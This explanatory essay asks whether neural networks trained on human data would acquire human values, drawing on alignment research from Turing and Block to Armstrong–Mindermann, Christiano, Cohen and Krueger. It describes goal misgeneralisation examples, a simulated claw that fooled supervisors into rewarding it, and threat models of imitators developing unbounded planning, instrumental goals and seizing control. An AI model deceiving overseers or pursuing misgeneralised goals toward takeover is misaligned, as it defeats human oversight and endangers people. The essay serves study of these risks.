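# Would a neural network trained on human data acquire human values?

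## The question and the terms it uses

Whether a neural network trained on human data would acquire human values is a question in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that act on values people would endorse, including in situations that training did not cover. Such systems are called *aligned*. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the program's outputs match a set of examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are first trained this way on text that people wrote, so the question is practical as well as philosophical.

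Suppose someone assembled a complete *record* of what people value, do and feel, including every choice, the circumstances in which a person made it, and the feelings that went with it. Nobody could collect such a record, but imagining it sets aside the objection that the data were too few or too biased. Call the process in human brains that produced all this behaviour the *human original*. A network that matches the record also runs some step-by-step computation, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the *learned algorithm*. The harder problem is that the learned algorithm need not be the same as the human original. If they differ, the network may act unlike a person in new situations.

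### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that such a network "learned human values" may mean only that it can predict them. Given a description of a dilemma, it outputs the verdict most people would reach. This ability doesn't require sharing those values, since a good swindler can also predict what other people value. Training for prediction probably produces this ability. *Alignment by default* observes that networks trained purely for prediction already contain simple, identifiable representations of concepts such as "tree", and human values might turn up in the same way.

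Or the network might act as a person would. An *imitation learner* is a system trained to give the output a person would give in the same situation, and a faithful one copies people's vices as well as their virtues. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* predicts that scaled-up language models, before any corrective training, will be about as well or badly aligned as humans are, and will share human selfishness.

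In the most demanding outcome, the network has human values and they drive what it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a system as having internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. On that definition, a network has human values if the outcomes that guide its choices are the ones people care about.

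Each outcome can occur without the others. Cohen and Hutter (2025) accept in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a reinforcement learner, a system trained to maximise a numerical reward, could work out what people want without choosing its actions by that standard. A system that looked up its actions in a vast table of recorded human actions would act like a person in every situation the table listed, but it would have no values.

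### How training selects outputs

The simplest kind of training is fitting a straight line to points on a graph, the example in Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*. Each choice of a and b in y = ax + b gives a candidate line, which is scored by the squared gap between its predictions and the actual points. A large network has billions of parameters instead of two, and no formula gives their best values, so engineers use gradient descent. A program works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats.

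For an imitation learner the usual error is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the person did in it, θ stands for the parameters, and p_θ is the probability the network gave to that action. A recorded action to which the network gave probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the error. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at certainty nothing. Next-word prediction is the same procedure, with the text so far as xᵢ and the next word as aᵢ. For language models this phase is *pretraining*. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant, often through reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners held close to a purely predictive base.

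The formula has no term for the method a network uses to arrive at its probabilities. Two networks that assign the same probabilities in every recorded situation get the same error, however they work internally, and once that error is at its minimum, gradient descent changes neither of them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general claim that such processes strengthen or weaken patterns inside a network according to the behaviour those patterns cause. Cohen and Hutter argue that updates will degrade any component that does not contribute to accuracy, so training does affect the method, but only through the outputs.

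### One function, many algorithms

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a system does from how it does it. Following the vision researcher David Marr, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the first the function a system computes and the second its algorithm. Marr's example was a cash register. Its function is addition, and its algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9 (University of Edinburgh, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*). An abacus reaches the same totals with beads, and a calculator does so with binary code (UMass Boston, 2020).

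A working abacus and a working calculator give the same totals. A machine that has only memorised the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 matches the calculator on those 10,000 sums but cannot answer 123 + 456. The machine and the calculator compute different functions, but testing only small numbers would not reveal the difference.

The Encyclopedia's example shows how easily this happens. It lists several algorithms for choosing the option with the highest expected value, including a shortcut that picks whatever pays best in the most likely outcome. On many everyday choices, nobody would notice the difference between the shortcut and a correct calculation. But given a 60 per cent chance of £10 or a certain £8, the shortcut selects the gamble, whose expected value is only £6.

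### A found wallet

Suppose that in some recorded cases of a found wallet, the owner stood to lose something and someone might find out what the finder did, while in all the others neither was true. People returned the wallet in the first kind of case and left it lying in the second. An owner rule ("return it because the owner's loss matters") and an exposure rule ("return it when someone may find out") would both fit every recorded case.

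| Owner loses something | Someone may find out | What the record shows | Owner rule | Exposure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Returned | Return | Return |
| No | No | Left | Leave | Leave |
| Yes | No | No case | Return | Do not return |
| No | Yes | No case | Leave | Return |

Both rules have zero training error. They give different answers for a wallet full of cash on an empty street and for a worthless wallet in front of a camera. Two yes-or-no facts allow 16 possible rules, and four of them fit the record, because it gives the answer for only two of the four combinations of facts. The other two that fit are "return it only if both facts hold" and "return it if either does".

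The record includes feelings, which narrows the possibilities, since a person who returned a wallet out of sympathy would have felt sympathy. But during training a feeling is one more output to match, so a network could predict the sympathy with one part of its machinery and choose the action with another.

Researchers have tested real people in the missing cases. In a field experiment across 40 countries, they handed in supposedly lost wallets and counted how many recipients contacted the owner. According to the University of Michigan, recipients reported 40 per cent of wallets without money, 51 per cent of those with a small sum and 72 per cent of those with a large one. Adding a key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to the finder, raised reporting by 9.2 percentage points in three countries, according to the Taipei Times (2019). The New Daily's *Would you return a lost wallet*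 (2019) reported that it made no difference whether co-workers, guards or cameras could see the handover. The exposure rule therefore fits people badly, and the owner rule is incomplete because the researchers also found that people are averse to seeing themselves as thieves.

A complete record would contain this experiment and count against the exposure rule. It would help only where somebody had run the right experiment, or where the two motives had led to different behaviour in ordinary life. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The rule is not identifiable from the table, and researchers proved in 2018 that values in general are not identifiable from behaviour without further assumptions.

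### What breaks the tie

A trained network still does something on the empty street, so something other than the record determines its behaviour. This is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Mitchell, who argued that consistency with the training examples is never enough to pick one generalisation.

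A very small model shows the bias. Let the score for returning a wallet be uL + vW, where L is 1 if the owner loses something, W is 1 if someone may find out, and both are otherwise 0. The target score is 1 for "return" and 0 for "leave". Since L and W are always equal in the record, every pair of weights with u + v = 1 fits perfectly, including the owner rule, (1, 0), and the exposure rule, (0, 1). For linear models with at least as many features as data points, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports a proof that standard stochastic gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that solution is (½, ½). On the empty street (L = 1, W = 0), it gives a score of ½, halfway between "return" and "leave". If the signal for onlookers were twice as strong, 2 where the owner's loss is 1, then four fifths of the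 score would come from onlookers and one fifth from the loss, even though human motives were the same.

Larger systems show similar preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects. Training had not determined which one the agents should pursue, yet a simple ranking of the objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence their choices more than colour did.

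*Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that every actual learning procedure, including deep networks, must have restrictive inductive biases. A bias can also help. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains the success of large networks by "soft" biases, which leave every solution available but favour those that tend to work on new data. It is an open question whether human values are the simplest explanation of human behaviour, but if they are, a preference for simplicity would push a network towards human values themselves.

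### Why a complete record still leaves gaps

It may seem that a big enough record would leave no missing rows. Describe each situation by a hundred yes-or-no features: is the finder alone, is there cash, is it raining. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Give each of them 70 years, which is generous when life expectancy at birth averaged perhaps 10 for most of human history, and one decision every second without sleep:

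117 × 10⁹ people × 70 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds a year ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ decisions

Even if every decision were different, the record would cover about one in five billion combinations. Just 68 features are enough to produce more combinations than there are decisions in the record.

It is easy to read too much into this number. Rain seldom affects whether someone should return a wallet, and a network that ignores irrelevant features can handle a huge number of combinations at once, which is how networks can handle new examples at all. But when features vary together in the record, as the owner's loss and the chance of exposure did, the record doesn't determine which of them can safely be ignored.

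The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training data come from, including how often each occurs. A situation unlike those is *out of distribution*. Low error on the training data is good evidence that a network will do well in new situations of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it will do well out of distribution.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, one way a network can fail out of distribution, the network stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, although its training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent shared its world with an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order,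 the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent in the video game CoinRun that was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

Plain incompetence looks different, as when Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. A wrongly specified training signal is also different, because the fault lies in what the developers rewarded. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that human supervisors were training to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the supervisors rewarded it because they thought it had gripped the ball.

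The wallet example can show all three failures. If the record wrongly listed kept wallets as returned, the fault would be in the signal. If the network produced gibberish on the empty street, it would be incompetent. If the record were accurate and the network matched it throughout training, but then competently pocketed the cash, its goal would have misgeneralised. None of this depends on the network having an inner wish. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires only that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there fit some other goal.

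*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a theorem. Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. If the goals differ widely in other situations, and the training method could produce any agent that is competent in training, then it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It assumes a method that doesn't favour some competent agents over others, whereas every real method has an inductive bias.

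### The argument and the main reply

With these terms the case for worry runs as follows.

1. Training scores a network only on the outputs it gives in the situations of the record.
2. Many algorithms match the record equally well, and some of them differ from the human original.
3. The record covers a minute share of possible situations, and outside that share some of the matching algorithms act unlike a person.
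4. Which algorithm the network learns depends on inductive bias as well as on the record, and nobody has shown that this bias favours the human original.
5. So a network could match the record perfectly and still act, in new situations, on values that people do not hold.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and replacing "could" with "probably would" in the conclusion would require evidence about what networks actually learn.

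The main reply is that matching human outputs may be enough. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A network that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner should imitate well. If its outputs stay close enough to a person's wherever it operates, the algorithm that produces them does not matter for safety. Even *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short early statement of the worry, lists among its doubts that "the approximation may be good enough". The reply requires the match to hold in situations where a failure would be catastrophic, and there is no record of a person with that much power.

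## Whether behaviour reveals the values behind it, 1950 to 2018

The idea that matching human outputs is enough goes back to the first years of computing, when the question was about thinking rather than values. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

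Philosophers have argued about the Turing test since 1950. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes one camp as seeing intelligence as something like a bad cold, and the other as seeing it as something like fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to stay off school because a cold has a hidden cause that may be absent, but nobody can fake fluent Italian for an hour, since speaking it that well is all that fluency amounts to. Values seem closer to the cold, because a nephew who hopes to inherit can be kind to his aunt for years, and her other visitors may never learn his motive.

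### A machine with every reply in store

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, a huge but finite number, and keep those in which one party's lines make sense. To make the machine convincing, they write those lines as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it searches again using everything typed so far.

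Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies came from the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, though that processing need not be human. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as people do but psychologists found a quite different mechanism in their heads. Likewise, a learned algorithm doesn't lack values just because it differs from the human original. The Aunt Bertha machine, however, would give her verdict on any moral dilemma without caring about it.

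Pruss (2024) describes a table closer to the imagined record. Suppose there is a fact about how one person, Alice, would answer any question after any conversation of up to a couple of hours. Then a table of all her answers is possible, even though nobody knows what most of them would be. It would have no missing rows, because it would include her answers to questions nobody ever asked her. Within the time limit, people who consulted the table would get exactly what Alice would have told them, so it would make no difference to them that the table has no values.

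### What the size of the table changes

Block argued that such a machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. The practical obstacle is the number of possible conversations. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences to the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

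Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest conversation a physically possible lookup table could cover. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, or 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. A table that filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (far smaller than any known particle), would last about 37 seconds. Allowing time for signals to cross the machine cuts this to 27 seconds, and a stricter physical limit on storage cuts it to 18. A universe ten times older would add 0.6 seconds. Shieber concluded that the memorising machine is no objection to Turing's test.

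This is encouraging for trained networks, within limits. A network that gives human answers across long and varied conversations can't be relying on stored answers alone. It must have some compact method that also works on new inputs. Shieber's earlier paper adds a statistical argument. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible questions has a probability below e^(−k/16) of getting more than three quarters right on k questions drawn at random. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

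The calculation depends on drawing the questions evenly from the whole range. A record of human life isn't an even sample, so a good score on it doesn't give the same bound for the empty street in the wallet example. Ruling out a lookup table also doesn't show which compact method the network uses.

A finite table also fails outside its entries, as the memorised sums did. The one-hour machine has no output stored for the sixty-first minute. Block replied that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. This reply defends his argument about the concept of intelligence, but anyone relying on the machine would still need to know where its entries stop.

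McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that Block's lookup table is mindless. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, other programs could in principle convert it into a table by working out all its replies in advance. McDermott argues that people should grant the table whatever mental states they would grant the original program, because the table would be the same program optimised, with a shorter lifespan. If he is right, Block's example doesn't prove that a lookup machine lacks values. But an observer still couldn't tell from an hour of good answers whether there was ever a mind behind them.

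### Inferring goals from choices

Block also recalls an older objection to reading minds from behaviour, which he credits to the philosophers Chisholm and Geach. What a desire leads someone to do depends on their other mental states. A person who wants ice cream will take what they are offered only if they believe it is ice cream and not, for example, axle grease. Someone who groans may be in pain and have ordinary preferences, or may feel no pain but have an overwhelming wish to seem in pain.

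Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to automate the inference. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. This is useful because a reward is usually a much shorter description of a task than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can carry over to new surroundings. A machine that learns the reward can also do better than the person it learned from.

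Researchers have known since Ng and Russell's work in 2000 that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes two familiar kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. The second comes from observing the agent in too few environments. A commuter who walks through a park to the station every day may like the park or may only want the train. If the council closes the park and the commuter walks round it to the station, the train was part of the reason. If an agent is perfectly rational, observing its behaviour in every possible environment removes this second ambiguity.

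People are not perfectly rational, so many methods assume that they are *noisily* rational, meaning that they choose each action a with probability proportional to e^V(a), where V(a) is its value to them. This makes better options more likely and treats mistakes as random, but real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose someone means to get up early but stays in bed nine mornings out of ten. The formula gives e^(V(bed) − V(up)) = 9, so V(bed) − V(up) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which implies that this person values staying in bed more than getting up. Observing more mornings with the same pattern would only strengthen that inference.

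### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The theorem concerns what happens when nobody knows how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Behaviour is a *policy* π, a rule that gives the person's action in each situation. A pair (p, R) fits if

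p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely, for every situation. This is more than the imagined record offers.

Even so, any reward, however absurd, fits the policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given.

### A choice between fruit and cake

A person is offered fruit or cake and takes the fruit. Here are three explanations, each with what a helpful machine would bring next time if it maximised the reward in that explanation.

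| Planner | Reward for fruit | Reward for cake | Person takes | Machine brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | +1 | −1 | Fruit | Fruit |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | +1 | Fruit | Cake |
| Built-in: takes fruit whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Fruit | Either |

Offering the person other menus doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. Whatever the person chooses, an observer can give that choice the highest reward and assume a rational planner, reverse the sign of every reward and assume an anti-rational planner, or assume a planner with the choice from every menu built in. The explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation and differ only in what would count as helping the person.

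A machine can't avoid the problem by hedging. If it brings the wrong item, the reward is −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, whether the person likes fruit or cake. That is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, for any policy the machine adopts, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the maximum.

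Suppose the same person orders fruit when choosing a day ahead but takes cake when the trolley arrives. Most people would say that this person prefers fruit and gives in to temptation. In this account, the reward stays at +1 for fruit and the planner has a bias. But the choices also fit a rational planner whose reward favours fruit the day before and cake at the table. A machine might keep the trolley away if it acted on the first account, but would bring it if it acted on the second. *Occam's razor is insufficient* notes that, to best serve an irrational person's preferences, a robot would take control away from them.

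### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that preference would also identify the values behind behaviour. They measured an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Any pair that fits yields the behaviour once the planner is applied to the reward, and that step takes only a few instructions. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Starting from a program for the behaviour, a few more instructions produce each of these:

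- a planner that follows the behaviour and ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-rational planner, with that same reward multiplied by −1.

All three pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible, and none contains anything a person would recognise as a value. The reversal also works on the intended pair. If the reward is given a minus sign and the planner flips the sign back before using it, the new pair predicts the same behaviour from exactly opposite values. The two pairs are almost the same length, and the intended one is not guaranteed to be the shorter.

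Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. The proof therefore assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign" are short. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't make simplicity identify the intended pair, at least if planners can take in the code that computes a reward. Nor does requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, because one can use the built-in planner in some situations and the rational planner in the rest.

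Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, since a correct account of human bias would have to include a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument.

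This part is open to a serious objection. The behaviour already reflects all those biases, so any program that produces it has to be complicated. If human brains work by applying a planner to a reward, then describing that mechanism may be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain it. Physicists still rely on simplicity even though someone could replace their laws with a list of everything that happens. The objection weakens the conjecture but doesn't affect the sign reversal, which is enough to make simplicity an unsafe guide to what someone wants.

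### What this means for a network that copies

In the wallet example, more data could distinguish the owner rule from the exposure rule. The theorem is stronger in this respect, because the explanations of the fruit choice lead to the same behaviour in every situation and even unlimited behavioural data could not distinguish them.

For the same reason, the theorem is less of a problem for a system that only copies behaviour. The harm in the table's last column came from a machine that inferred a reward and then pursued it with a better planner than the person's. A system that only copies does neither. If it matched π in every situation, it would take the fruit, whichever pair best described it. It still has the earlier difficulty of matching π in situations missing from the record. The theorem is therefore an objection to inferring values from a record and optimising them, but we can conclude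 little from it about how likely a trained network is to misbehave.

### Whether reports of feelings would settle it

Including feelings in the imagined record doesn't break the tie. The person could say that they like fruit and regretted the cake, but saying so is also an action, and π includes it. The anti-rational planner still fits the record. It describes someone who hates fruit, takes it anyway, and reports enjoying it, because each of these acts scores lowest on the reversed reward. That description is ridiculous because we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they like. Block's perfect pretender of pain raises the same difficulty, because the pretender's groans and answers to a doctor's questions are all part of the performance.

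If the record contained people's actual feelings, correctly labelled, and not just their reports of them, it would include evidence beyond behaviour, and the theorem as proved would no longer apply. Such a record would rule out the possibility that a person secretly hates fruit, but it still wouldn't establish how feelings bear on values. Someone may feel relief after telling a lie and still value honesty, or enjoy a cigarette and wish they didn't want it. To infer values from feelings, an observer has to decide which feelings reveal what a person cares about and which reveal a weakness.

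People's reports of their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the reports change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A complete record would contain the answers given under each order, and somebody would have to choose between them.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour alone does not provide these. Plausible examples are "people usually mean what they say about their likes" and "a choice that someone regrets on reflection was probably a mistake". Either would favour the ordinary explanation of the fruit and cake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be the case from what is the case without a further premise.

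People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann took as evidence that humans already share the assumptions needed to do so. They hoped that a small set of these assumptions would be enough and that the rest could be learned from data. They thought one method then under review was promising. It starts by assuming that a person is noisily rational, which supplies some of the information that evidence can't, and then adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors.

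Human data is full of people applying these assumptions, in gossip, court judgments and apologies, so a network trained on it could learn to predict that most people would call the cake a lapse. For the network to also treat that verdict as the correct account of what the person values, its developers would have to build that in or hope that training produces it.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might reduce the guesswork in inferring their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat, but he has been betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. Both motives explain the call, even though the two rewards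 are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, her code could reveal whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

That works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and nothing in a brain is labelled. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would still want a function that maps the brain's state to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Using brain recordings as training data would raise the same problem of interpretation.

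## Imitating people as a safety plan, and the first objection, 2015 to 2019

A system that only copies people doesn't have to work out what they value, so it avoids the problems of inferring a reward and pursuing it. Some AI safety researchers had already considered building advanced AI this way, but they soon asked whether a very good copy could still be dangerous.

### Why a copycat looked safe

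Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined the idea in blog posts from 2015 and 2016. *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat", which works out how its user would act and does the same. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. This reason for trusting it is easy to understand, and nobody has to write down what human values are.

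Christiano thought that the obvious practical objections had answers. A person can't be in the machine's situation, but they can operate the machine by remote control, so that their actions take the same form as the machine's. Copying also doesn't have to limit the machine to human abilities, because the person can use other AI systems while producing the examples. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that much of machine learning was already imitation. Translation systems copied human translators, and object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures. Christiano thought the danger in scaling up such methods was that they might stop working and developers would replace them.

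Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour sufficiently well "should be aligned as well". Their caveats are mostly about usefulness. The examples would have to come from experts, which is expensive. Recorded actions may also barely reflect important steps in solving a problem, such as noticing an analogy with a different field. The agent would have to keep behaving well in novel situations, where a learned reward might generalize better than learned behaviour. Even a perfect imitator could outperform the people it copies only in speed and consistency. Leike and colleagues concluded that imitation was unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run, though it might produce useful research assistants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that imitation has real safety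 benefits, but that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it learned from.

The sentence from Leike and colleagues has two conditions: the imitation must be good enough, and the behaviour being imitated must already be aligned.

### A robot that copies only the failures

Christiano eventually rejected simple mimicry because machines and people have different abilities. For example, a person teaching a robot to stack blocks might build the tower in about 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials and have it collapse in the rest. The robot needs 10 seconds to build the tower, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does, so its failures would imitate the person more closely than its successes.

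If the robot's aim is to do what the person does as often as possible, it should fail every time. Slow stacking never matches a recorded action, while failing matches 5 per cent of them. The usual training error for imitation gives the same answer. Suppose the robot's chance of stacking the blocks in 3 seconds is stuck at some tiny number ε. Its average error per trial is then

−0.95 log ε − 0.05 log p(fail)

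The robot cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when the robot fails as often as it can. The person wants a tower built slowly, but none of the examples show that.

To prefer the slow tower, somebody has to decide that the tower matters and the speed doesn't. Copying was supposed to make such value judgements unnecessary. This one is easy for blocks, but it would be much harder for a network that could almost match a doctor or a judge.

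Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, replied to this example in 2019 that a good predictor with enough data will learn every human behavior it is able to learn. Cohen thought that wanting it to solve the task by other means was just wishing for a more capable safe AI. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the robot is useless, but it doesn't restore the promise that the robot will never do anything its user wouldn't, since nobody would choose to knock the tower over every time.

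*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also by Christiano, suggests a partial remedy in which the person does the task in a way the machine can copy. It describes a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Eva sees two attempts at the task and guesses which one is Hugh's. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh. Hugh has to complete the task but otherwise tries to pass as Arthur, so Hugh would learn to stack blocks in 10 seconds and Arthur could then copy him. The game never rewards Arthur for changing anything in the outside world, which Christiano thought made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

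The method works only if both players can do the task in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move by copying Hugh. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which human players sometimes collect a star and Arthur can't learn to. Eva may adopt the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars and scores very few points, although it could have scored as well as a person. Christiano concluded that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal directly, which gives developers a reason to choose another method.

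### A house full of people to copy

Cohen's reply to Christiano appeared in the discussion of Cohen's 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*. The plan in the post was to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, pictures and recordings, and log what they typed in response. A program would learn to respond as the group did, and at some point its developers would stop the learning. They could then run many copies, each much faster than a person. Cohen asked whether enough of these copies could police the world and prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AI.

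One commenter objected that a careless team might build something dangerous before anyone built an imitation accurate enough to be safe. Such an imitation seemed a much narrower target than human-level AI in general, and it needed more specialised data. Cohen answered that an AI would also need a good model of people to take over the world, because it would have to anticipate how they would resist. The commenter replied that a very rough model of human *values* would be enough for that, since the AI would only need to know that people would oppose it, whereas a safe imitation would have to get those values right.

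Cohen didn't think a model's copies of people would have to be exact. Modeling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, and small or moderate errors don't seem likely to end the world. Cohen also expected the people running the copies to keep control, because they could reward and punish the copies as employers do their workers.

### Why a small error in a planner might matter

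In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, posted in January 2019, David Krueger gives a three-step argument that small errors could be dangerous after all.

1. Training a flexible model to imitate human decisions, with a reasonable preference for simplicity, should yield a good approximation of the process that produces those decisions. That process includes planning.
2. The approximation will not be exactly right.
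3. The result might therefore be an AI that plans, but not in the way or for the ends that people do. Such a planner would probably have *instrumental goals*, meaning goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources. That could make it dangerous.

The argument doesn't depend on training going badly. A mistake in a planner can affect every decision, and the planner will then act on that mistake competently. In a network that had memorised its answers and had no planner, a mistake in one answer would affect only that answer. Krueger adds that the same worry applies to copying any process that plans a long way ahead, not just people.

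Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or whose *utility* (a number for how good an outcome is) can't go above some maximum. The AI might learn to plan as the person does, but without the limit.

### A shopkeeper with a ten-year horizon

Suppose a shopkeeper accepts a proposal if it increases total profit over the next ten years, and ignores everything after that. Another planner counts profits over the shop's full 100-year life. Figures are in thousands of pounds.

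| Proposal | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years | Ten-year planner | Planner with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the roof: pay 5, then save 1 a year for 9 years | +4 | +4 | Accept | Accept |
| Hire an assistant for one year at a loss of 2 | −2 | −2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Open on Sundays: earn an extra 1 every year | +10 | +100 | Accept | Accept |
| Buy every rival shop: lose 20 a year for 10 years, then gain 30 a year | −200 | +2,500 | Refuse | Accept |

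The record contains only the first three decisions. Both planners fit them perfectly, and both have the same goal, profit. The offer to buy every rival shop is new, and the two planners would handle it differently. A network that had learned the planner with no limit would have copied the shopkeeper perfectly until that offer came.

A preference for simplicity may make matters worse. The rule "add up all future profits" is shorter than "add up the profits of the next ten years", because it leaves out a number. Krueger similarly said, in the discussion of Cohen's post, that superhuman planning is presumably simpler than human planning "according to most reasonable priors". A *prior* is the plausibility a learner assigns to each explanation before it receives any data.

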